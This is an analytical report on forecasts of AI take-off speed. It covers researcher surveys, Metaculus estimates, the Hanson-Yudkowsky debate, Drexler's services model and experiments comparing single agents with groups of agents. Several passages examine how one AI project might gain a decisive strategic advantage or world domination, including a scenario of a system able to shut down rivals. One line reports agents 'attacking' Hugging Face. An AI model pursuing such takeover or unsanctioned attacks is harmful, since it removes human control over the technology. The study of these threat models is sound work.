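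AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports that the median date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake.

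The survey team also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team draws its list from. This could especially affect answers about take-off. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers, although 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. A survey with more company staff would therefore probably show faster take-offs, but it might not be more accurate, because people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies.

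### How the wording moved a date by 69 years

Changing the wording of a question can change the answers even when the event hardly changes, which psychologists call a framing effect. The 69-year gap that the AI Futures Project cites is an extreme example. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do all tasks and others when machines would be able to do all occupations.

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up every job. Full automation of occupations should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, or at most slightly later if combining the tasks is hard. The forecasts put it decades later:

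| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations, because the survey software assigned the questions at random. Each aggregate also draws on many answers. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

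Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably made them give a later date for the automation of all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

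Of the jobs that people named, the largest group, 91, fell under computer and mathematical occupations, and the next largest, 77, under the life, physical and social sciences. Respondents also expected the automation of AI researchers to come later than machines that could do every task, which is inconsistent if AI research is a task or a set of tasks. Forecasts of a fast take-off usually assume that AI research will be automated relatively early, so that AI can start improving itself before it can do everything else. Many of the researchers seem to have assumed the opposite, which could explain some of their scepticism.

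The forecasts also depended on the form of answer requested. Half the participants gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 or 40 years. In 2023 the forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years for the first group and after 34 years for the second.

The effect is too large for the take-off answers to be read precisely. Together, the 2023 medians imply that if human-level AI arrives in 2047, there is about a 60% chance that AI will be vastly better than people at all professions by 2077. Yet in the same survey, the chance of AI merely being able to do all occupations doesn't reach 50% until 2116, 39 years later. Combining medians from different groups is crude, but no reasonable method would reconcile answers that far apart.

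### Metaculus forecasts of the gap in months

The forecasting website Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can enter. A question by the user casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks how long it will take to get from "weak AGI" to superintelligence. At the end of October 2025, the combined estimate from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) asks the same about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. The estimate for that question was 21.2 months in November 2025.

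Weak AGI is a low bar on Metaculus, where one AI system must pass a set of tests that includes a text-based Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. Superintelligence is a very high bar, roughly AI that is better than people at every task. Going from weak AGI to superintelligence should therefore take longer than a take-off that starts with AI that can already do everything. Yet the Metaculus forecasters' medians for the first are two to three years, while researchers' answers to AI Impacts imply about 20 years for the second. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so people who find a fast take-off plausible may be overrepresented.

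There is also a great deal of uncertainty around the medians. In July 2025, when Metaculus's estimate of the gap to superintelligence was 29.9 months, the middle half of the forecast ran from about 8 months to 10 years, with a 12% chance of more than 50 years. The estimate had been 42.2 months in November 2024, on an earlier copy of the question by casens. Because it moved by about a year within eight months, and nobody observed a take-off in that time, it gives only a loose idea of how long one would last.

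*Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an essay written for a Metaculus contest, tested whether the site's direct forecasts of take-off time agreed with its forecasts on related questions. The median for weak AGI was then 2042, and two direct questions gave take-off times of 13.5 and 7.15 months, which would put superintelligence in about 2043. But the site's median for a more demanding kind of AGI, still much weaker than superintelligence, was 2057, about 14 years after the implied date for superintelligence.

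Their economic and scientific forecasts implied an even slower take-off. They didn't expect growth in gross world product to average more than 6% over ten years until 2081, or an AI to win a Nobel prize until 2192. The essay treats most of this as mild evidence against a fast take-off, but acknowledges that people forecasting growth may not have been thinking about AI. Forecasters could have removed the contradiction either by lengthening the take-off or by moving the economic dates closer, so it doesn't show which answers were wrong.

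The conflict between the forecasts for the two kinds of AGI has since shrunk. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for the more demanding kind. Adding 32.6 months to August 2028 puts superintelligence in the spring of 2031, about a year and a half before the more demanding AGI, instead of 14 years before it. The exact figure means little because it combines a take-off estimate from 2025 with dates from 2026. But forecasters now expect weak AGI much sooner than they did when the essay appeared and, if anything, a longer take-off after it.

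The site's accuracy on such questions is largely unknown. The two take-off questions stay open until a superintelligence appears or the 23rd century begins, so forecasters have had no outcomes to learn from.

### Panels that put AGI decades away

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates are more than 20 years later than company leaders' predictions of AGI within a year.

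Panelists gave those dates on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it had arrived by then. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by that year. Without the assumption, the experts' median date would therefore be later than 2050, though multiplying medians is only approximate.

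The definition is also demanding, since it requires AGI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company leader who calls a system AGI if it makes one important discovery could be right about 2026 while the panel was right about 2050. But the definition can't explain the whole disagreement. The AI Futures Project sets about as high a bar for top-expert AI, yet in November its forecasters thought AI might well reach it before 2028. Some of the difference may be due to timing, because the panel answered half a year earlier, before much of the year's progress.

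*Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, explains that the institute asks for specific, numerical forecasts and measures their accuracy over time. This lets it find out who is wrong, which one-off surveys cannot do. The institute says that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 date may therefore be too late, although benchmarks test only some of the work that the definition covers.

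A looser definition of AGI brings much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed, so roughly one in six must have thought that AGI existed but superintelligence did not. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points even if the 103 people were a perfectly random sample, which is unlikely in an online poll by a news site.

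### Why expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting

AI researchers know which methods work and which problems remain unsolved, but predicting a take-off also requires judging investment, chip supply, politics and how a company behaves when AI does its research. Researchers get quick feedback on their experiments but almost none on predictions about the distant future. Grace and colleagues point out that experts in many subjects have forecast poorly, and that their participants were experts in AI rather than forecasting. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

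Averaging a large sample reduces the errors that differ from person to person, because they tend to cancel out, but not the errors that everyone shares. With 300 independent answers, the personal part of the error in the average shrinks by a factor of about 17, the square root of 300. The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations remained with hundreds of answers on each side, so most of it must be shared error in at least one of the two groups.

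In 2023 the researchers expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics on its own, which puts the solution no earlier than 2043. If Patel's account of the Millennium Prize problem is right, AI needed only three years. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did, so general forecasting skill hasn't made up for limited knowledge of AI.

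Those misses were about how soon AI would acquire an ability, so we can't infer from them whether the take-off estimates are also too slow. Researchers could be wrong about mathematics and still be right that chips or experiments will hold back superintelligence. The surveys do show what researchers believed. In 2023, about half of them gave the intelligence explosion argument at least a roughly even chance of being right, but the typical researcher thought superintelligence was unlikely within two years of human-level AI. The argument they judged referred only to "AI systems" doing research, so we can't tell from their answers whether they pictured one system improving itself or thousands of systems in competing firms.

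## Would one unified system improve faster than many separate ones?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with their in-person debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to change the world quickly, with the economy doubling in a month to a year. But he thought AIs, firms and people would speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one system to get far ahead of the others.

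It is much easier to show that a unified system gets more out of a given amount of research than to show that one project could improve faster than all the others combined.

### The argument for unification

Suppose someone finds a better way to choose AI experiments. Human researchers each have to learn it, and some will learn it badly. Yudkowsky says in the debate that the first person to discover Bayes' theorem did not become a Bayesian, because people can't rewrite their own minds. A company that builds the method into an AI model can replace every running copy with the updated one, so the whole system gets the method at once.

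The parts of a unified system can share a discovery freely, whereas between firms it may be held up by a patent or a negotiation, or stay secret for good. Firms also repeat each other's failed experiments without knowing it, because they seldom publish their failures. A unified system needs to test a bad idea only once, provided that its parts keep a record of what they have tried.

One project can also redesign several parts together. Independent suppliers usually keep the connections between their products fixed so that the products keep working together. A better kind of memory might be useless until someone also changes how the model learns, and a firm that controls only the memory can't make that change. Yudkowsky considers the extreme case of an AI that fully understands its own design. He argues that it could change all of that design, including the part that designs the changes, whereas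 natural selection hardly ever changed how natural selection works, and science has left the human brain as it was.

Shared goals and memory are supposed to keep a unified system from splitting into factions as it grows. Copies that pursue the same goal have no reason to hide results from each other or to take secrets to a rival, as a human employee might. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points to insect colonies, whose members share genetic interests and don't seem to have human-style group conflicts. Running copies of one model doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If a company tells two copies to get the best results for different teams, they may well compete.

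The remaining step is reinvestment: an AI could use each improvement to search for the next one, whereas natural selection couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation. Good's original argument began with a machine far better than people at everything. Yudkowsky thinks a much less capable machine would be enough to start the process, since an AI could be very good at computer science while still poor at manipulating people.

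The speed at which gains are reinvested can matter as much as their size. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same surplus on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, the corresponding delay is the time one full turn of the self-improvement loop takes. A unified system can shorten it by cutting out publication, bargaining and relearning, but its experiments and training runs still take as long as anyone else's.

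If all this is right, a small lead can grow into a large one. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't get further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, our ancestors left chimpanzees behind because practically none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzees. In the most extreme local explosion he describes, the nearest rival starts seven days behind and ends up facing a system powerful enough to shut it down.

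None of these steps shows how large the advantage would be. A unified system that avoided all duplicated work might save a third of its research budget, which would be very useful but wouldn't allow one project to beat ten. Unity also has disadvantages. Identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so a thousand of them can overlook the same good idea, and a harmful change reaches every part as quickly as a helpful one. Yudkowsky also says that a very large AI would have to split into pieces with local goals if it couldn't move information around internally fast enough.

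### Hanson's objections and the replies to them

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are all useful for improving each other. The company keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood before almost anyone else that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without having become radically productive. Hanson attributes this to the thousands of small insights that useful tools require, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

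Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Better screens and documents helped the team, but the brains designing the next tools stayed the same, so each gain contributed only a little to the next. A few months before this exchange, Hanson had argued that an AI able to change its own design might still lack the wisdom to change it usefully. I. J. Good's premises don't establish that it would have that wisdom, and experience with language models gives Hanson's argument some support. Engineers can already change any number inside a model they own, but they can rarely tell which changes would help without running an expensive training process. Still, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI that does the research itself.

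Hanson claims more generally that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that the biggest advances make up only a small part of the total. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites as evidence that the most cited papers in an academic field receive a fairly small fraction of its citations, and that the best locomotives available at each date since about 1800 improved mostly in small jumps. Big ideas also need many small ones to make them work. If AI develops in the same way, no team is likely to find a single secret that puts it too far ahead for others to catch up.

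But a unified system could make the small innovations itself. A company with a hundred thousand copies of a capable AI researcher would have something like Hanson's large community inside its own data centres. His objection is strong against a small team with one brilliant idea, but much weaker against a project that can multiply its researchers. It still has some force, because many small insights come from customers, chip makers and other specialists whom the project can't copy. Small steps can also come quickly. In the same interview, Hanson predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because he expected no sudden leaps, and that forecast now looks far too slow.

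*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces fifteen arguments against a local explosion from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson compares the idea to a comic-book plot in which a lone genius builds a genius AI in a secret lair. One of his arguments gives a different account of the chimpanzees. Hanson thinks that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that this required only modest differences between brains. On either account, the species that could pool its improvements pulled ahead. That is evidence for pooling, but human culture grew among millions of separate minds, so pooling evidently doesn't require a single system. Muehlhauser calls Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the local explosion, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites are weaker than Hanson's confident wording suggests.

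Separate systems can get many of the benefits of unification through trade, which is the most direct objection to the claim that one unified system would improve faster. An AI developer can often earn more by selling an innovation to everyone than by using it alone. Yudkowsky, describing an intelligence explosion spread across many systems, compares this to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and uses the money to buy more books. He notes that such an explosion could still leave people out, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

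Yudkowsky replies that nobody would sell a sufficiently powerful discovery. He imagines a simple trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. The finder would refuse a billion dollars for it, since keeping it secret for those five seconds would be worth far more, and no rival is likely to find the same trick in that time. Yudkowsky calls this example too extreme to be plausible even for him, but he uses it to show that large enough returns on reinvestment outweigh every other condition. This is the main reason he leans towards a local explosion. At lower returns, secrecy is expensive, because a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue that would have paid for its next round of chips.

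In 2008 Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could exchange much of value, because AI projects differed so widely in design. Hanson expected the designs to converge, as they do in most technologies. By 2013 Yudkowsky had accepted that spreading improvements had sped up progress in open-source chess programs, and he no longer considered a distributed explosion completely unthinkable. Hanson was mostly right that designs would converge. Nearly every leading language model now uses some version of the transformer, so an improvement found at one company is often useful at the others. Knowledge is harder to transfer between finished models, because models trained separately store it in different arrangements of numbers, and engineers can't simply add one model's numbers to another's.

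Hanson's other main objection is that any one project is tiny beside the world economy. Katja Grace (2014) led an online discussion, *Superintelligence 7*, of Bostrom's chapter on "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this requirement too strict, because an AI could steal what it needed or aim at a narrow target such as the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise.

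A larger project would need a smaller increase. By the same arithmetic, one with a budget of $100 billion would need a 100-fold increase. A project trying only to improve faster than other AI developers would need less still, because it would have to outpace only their AI research. Hanson's comparison with the whole economy is therefore a better objection to the claim that one project could take over the world than to the claim that it could improve faster than its competitors.

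Before Bostrom's crossover, most of a system's improvement still comes from outside. Grace observed that the rest of the world must then be improving at a similar speed, which suggests that the first project to cross over will have rivals close behind it. Bostrom's answer depends on how long the take-off lasts. In *Superintelligence* he expected the gaps between projects to resemble the years that separated countries in building nuclear weapons and rockets. If the first project leads by a year and the take-off lasts a month, it finishes alone, but if it leads by a month and the take-off lasts three years, several projects go through the take-off almost together.

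Hanson also relies on economic history. Humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar factor, and the gains from farming and industry were spread among competitors much more evenly than those from earlier transitions. He thinks this is mainly because information had come to leak more easily. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that past trends are a guide only if the new event works roughly as the old ones did. Nobody would use the history of growth to predict the effect of a 100-megaton bomb, for example, without first having a reason to think the economy would continue after the blast. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to arguments based on comparing humans with chimpanzees.

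Despite this, Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what would decide the question. Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead, including unequal resources, early wins that make later wins easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, common standards and dependence on each other's products keep competitors close together. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added, among other things, how quickly a competitor can use its own output to improve itself.

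### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that recursive improvement doesn't need a unified agent. He notes that people develop AI today through many different tasks, such as designing, training and testing systems. AI can automate these tasks with separate, specialised services, which then help to build better services, including better ones for AI development. The technology improves recursively even though no program rewrites itself.

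Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do anything people expect of a superintelligence, including developing new services as needed. An agent would be just one of the products. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), an EA Global talk on the same subject, he predicts that developers will quickly build each advance in algorithms into a growing range of services.

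Drexler also argues that any technique that would let an AI improve itself would first speed up ordinary research and development, because developers could use it as a tool. A self-improving agent would therefore have to overtake an AI industry that was already moving much faster than today's. He concludes that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in recursive improvement.

A defender of unification could answer that someone still has to make the services work together. Every hand-over needs an agreed format, and a change that improves one service can break another. An AI with a view of the whole research process might find that the data, the training method and the test all have to change at once, which no single service would discover by doing its own job well. Drexler maintains that the services approach gives up neither efficiency nor generality, and he sees an advantage in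 competing services being able to check each other's work. Experiments with groups of agents could measure how much time and effort coordination takes in practice.

Even if Drexler is right that AI can improve quickly without a unified agent, many separate owners might still make slower progress than one. A single company could run all the services he describes, keep their code in one place and store every result where all of them could use it. Every improvement would then be available to the whole system at once, even though the system contained no unified agent. Drexler himself favours pooling what AI systems learn, and gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which develop faster if a central system learns from the experience of every vehicle. His case counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a single self-rewriting mind, but does little to show that a divided industry would keep up with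 a well-organised company.

### An illustration with numbers

Imagine that one project does 20% of the world's AI research and that all other developers pool the remaining 80% perfectly. These numbers are invented. Let $e$ be how much the project gets from each unit of research compared with the others. Let $a$ be the share of the others' results that the project absorbs, and $b$ the share of the project's results that leak to them. Their rates of progress are

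$$\text{project} = 0.2e + 0.8a \qquad\qquad \text{others} = 0.8 + 0.2eb$$

and the project is faster only if

$$e > 4 \times \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

| Share of others' results the project absorbs | Share of its own results that leak | Efficiency the project must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4 times the others' |
| 50% | 0% | 2 times |
| 75% | 0% | equal to the others' |
| 50% | 50% | 4 times |
| 90% | 50% | 0.8 times |

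If no results pass between the project and the others, then to keep pace the project must get four times as much from each unit of research as they do. If it is no more efficient than they are and none of its results leak to them, it must absorb more than 75% of their results to improve faster than they do.

Secrecy helps the project only when it is one-sided. If the project and everyone else each get half of the other's results, the project still needs to be four times as efficient, the same as if they shared nothing. A company does best if it reads everything others publish, buys what they sell and publishes nothing itself. It then grows faster than the rest by using their improvements, so its success wouldn't show that a unified system could do without them. Its advantage shrinks if rivals start keeping their results from it.

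Assuming a perfect pool favors Hanson's argument, because real competitors also keep secrets from each other. Suppose the 80% outside the project belongs to four equal rivals who share half their results with each other and nothing with the project. Each rival then progresses at $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$, and the project needs to be only 2.5 times as efficient to match it. If the rivals share nothing at all, any advantage in efficiency puts the project ahead.

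Adding up results in this way also ignores diminishing returns. If four times as much research produces only twice as much progress, a project that exchanges nothing with the perfect pool needs twice the progress from its own research, rather than four times. The illustration also leaves out reinvestment, which would make $e$ change over time. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the project's efficiency rises as its AI improves, until it passes the threshold. In Hanson's, everyone's AI improves at about the same rate and $e$ stays near one. The equations of accelerating growth can describe either case, so evidence is needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

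### How quickly results spread

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open model, while customers can use a closed one but not download it. Four months is short by the standards of most industries, and Hanson would have expected a delay of roughly that size.

The figure doesn't show whether followers catch up by copying a method or by finding it independently. The difference has little effect on how far behind they are but a large effect on $a$ and $b$ in the illustration. The gap may also be larger than it looks. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a developer can make an open model seem closer to the best closed models than it is by tuning it to do well on popular tests.

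Research results spread between developers in several ways. Researchers read each other's papers and change jobs. Developers can train a model on a rival model's answers, which passes on some of the rival's abilities without access to its files. Firms can also build on a model they pay to use. Nvidia's agent system AVO, for example, ran on Claude Opus 5, so Nvidia benefited from Anthropic's research without repeating it.

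Theft would be the fastest way for a rival to catch up. *Summary of Situational Awareness* condenses a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence about a year after AGI. It warns that American safety efforts would mostly be irrelevant if someone else stole the files of an AGI. A thief would get everything the model had learned without needing to understand it. Unified systems are particularly vulnerable because a project that puts all its improvements into one model can lose them all in one theft. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, and would fall behind again once the project had trained a successor.

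A delay in months also becomes harder to interpret as research speeds up. If AI made the leading company's research ten times faster while the delay stayed at four months, the followers would be 40 months behind at today's pace of progress. If copying also became ten times faster, the delay would shrink to about 12 days and the followers would be no further behind than they are now. AI can help a company read papers and reproduce methods more quickly, but it can't help anyone imitate a model that its developer hasn't released and whose methods nobody has leaked.

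### One company running many copies

The most likely form of unified system is a large company that runs thousands of copies of its own model and uses many of them for AI research. This differs from both Yudkowsky's lone self-rewriting program and Hanson's open market. Most of the argument for unification applies inside such a company. Managers can update every copy to the latest version, teams don't have to sell their results to each other, and engineers can change the model, its memory and its training together. Some waste remains, because the copies may not share a memory and teams still compete for computing power.

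The company's dealings with everyone else look much more like Hanson's account. It sells access to its models because it needs the money. It uses the same basic design as its rivals, buys chips from outside and hires people who know how other companies work. The company is also huge, unlike the small team with a secret insight that Hanson ridiculed.

So far, the intermediate case fits Hanson's prediction better. Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs and improvements that stayed with whoever made them, but developers have converged on one design and are a few months apart. However, this evidence comes from a period when people still directed most of the research. Hanson's case rests on companies needing to sell their products and copy each other, and both needs could weaken once AI does most of the work. A company with enough money might keep its best model for its own research and release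 only weaker ones, and it would then also have less need of outside ideas.

Yudkowsky allowed that the outcome might depend on policy. He thought that if the conditions were finely balanced, supporters could give a well-intentioned project enough money, computing power and talent to stay ahead, even when improvement would otherwise have been spread across many projects. Governments could presumably also make it harder for one project to stay ahead, by requiring companies to share safety-relevant methods or by limiting how long they may use a model internally before outsiders can examine it.

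## Experiments comparing single AI agents with groups of agents

The case for unification depends on how much a system gains when its parts share what they find. Researchers have begun to measure this on a small scale with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. They give the same task to one agent and to a group. In the more useful experiments, they also give both the same computing budget, because otherwise the group may win only by doing more work. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the choice between using a fixed budget to make one agent stronger, by letting it work for longer, and using it to run many agents in parallel.

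These experiments don't directly compare a unified system with a divided industry, because most of the groups are copies of one model working for one project and so are at least loosely unified. Groups whose members have no contact with each other are the most like separate firms. The most relevant comparison for the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky is therefore between those groups and groups that share their results.

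### Equal budgets and different kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task. They organised the agents in five ways. A single agent did everything in one sequence of steps. Independent agents worked alone, and a program simply joined their answers. Peer-to-peer agents debated in rounds to reach a consensus. In a centrally directed group, a lead agent divided up the task and checked the results. The hybrid design was the same, but some workers could also contact each other. All five had the same instructions, tools and total number of working steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a group.

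The table gives the single agent's average success rate on four of the tasks, and how much higher or lower each group's rate was in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Centrally directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

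Financial analysis gained most from using a group because it splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time. A single agent working on a question about a merger searched the news, then the company's filings, and continued one source at a time, but did not search widely enough. A group could search several sources at once. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged six blocks and crafted the wall. A centrally directed group gave the recipe to one agent, had a second check supplies that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Delegating the first two jobs saved no time, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget.

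On real software problems from the coding site GitHub, every kind of group did between 2% and 15% worse than a single agent. On command-line tasks, some of which involved machine learning, groups of independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, and centrally directed groups did 19% worse. These two tests are the closest of the six to AI research, but each model attempted only 20 problems in each design, so differences of a few per cent mean little.

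Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than 45% of a set of tasks. Groups may still be useful as models improve, because people will give better models harder work, and even an excellent agent may start with a low chance of success on an open research problem. The statistical analysis behind the 45% figure explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, and according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

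The better of the two coordinated designs in the table was about 15% more successful than independent agents in financial analysis and about twice as successful in Minecraft, and the gains on the other two tasks fell in between. This favours sharing between agents, but the comparison puts the independent agents at a disadvantage because nobody picked the best of their answers, whereas customers in a market can at least compare products.

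*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, in which agents plan search routes through a building. Three connected agents met the required standard in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 31 for the best of three independent agents and 32 for a single agent. The independent agents were faster, though, with a median time of about four and a half minutes against seven for the connected team. On a harder version with two floors, six connected agents met the standard on both floors in 19 runs, compared with 16 for the best of six independent agents and nine for a single agent. Some of the team's advantage over the single agent may come from extra work, since on the first map the team called the model 47 times and the single agent 28 times.

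### How groups waste effort

An agent working alone can see its whole history, while members of a group have to compress what they know into messages. Kim and colleagues measured the resulting overhead, relative to a single agent, at 58% for independent agents, 285% for centrally directed ones and 515% for the hybrid design. They also estimated from the agents' working records that independent groups multiplied errors by 17.2 and centrally directed groups by 4.4. These factors describe extra work caused by failures of coordination; groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

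*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a study in which Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of groups of AI agents using seven popular software frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor system design, agents misunderstanding or obstructing each other, and inadequate checking. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the study, adds that clearer roles and better direction were not enough to solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough either.

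OpenAI's experience since then gives some reason to doubt that last conclusion. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that earlier models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and formed teams without being told to. Brown attributes the change mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. Kim and colleagues tested older models, so their results probably understate how well today's agents can cooperate.

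A single agent can get some of the benefits of a group. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes one agent that chooses from a library of specialist skills and comes close to a group's performance with less text and less delay. The agent starts to choose badly when the library has too many similar skills. Checking may be harder for a single agent to combine with other work. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), single agents on long tasks used at most 14% of their output for verification and mostly left it until the end, when an early mistake could already have spoiled all the later work.

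The best size for a group may be small. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications each used the fewest tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) in groups of about eight. In larger groups, coordination took up a growing share of their output. But tokens measure cost, and a company in a hurry might pay for a larger group if it finished sooner.

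### Amdahl's law and the steps that must wait

Even perfect coordination can't speed up work that has to happen in order. mempko's *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies to AI agents a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a share $s$ of a job must be done in sequence and $n$ agents divide the rest equally, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{n}}$$

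As $n$ grows, the speed-up approaches an upper limit of $1/s$. If 20% of a project must be done in sequence, no number of agents can make it more than five times faster.

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, 20 of them spent on steps that must be done in sequence. The middle column below is calculated using Amdahl's law. The last column also includes 0.1 days of coordination per agent, which is an invented figure.

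| Agents | Days with free coordination | Days with coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 28 | 29 |
| 28 | 22.9 | 25.7 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 120.1 |

If coordination adds no overhead, the first nine extra agents save 72 days and the last 900 save less than a day. With overhead, 28 agents would finish fastest, and a thousand would take longer than one agent working alone.

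*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) treats sequential steps and duplicated work as central problems in AI research. Training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. Agents must also avoid duplicating each other's work, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. He thinks this could produce a large one-time gain, after which the limit on parallel research would depend on how quickly coordination methods improve.

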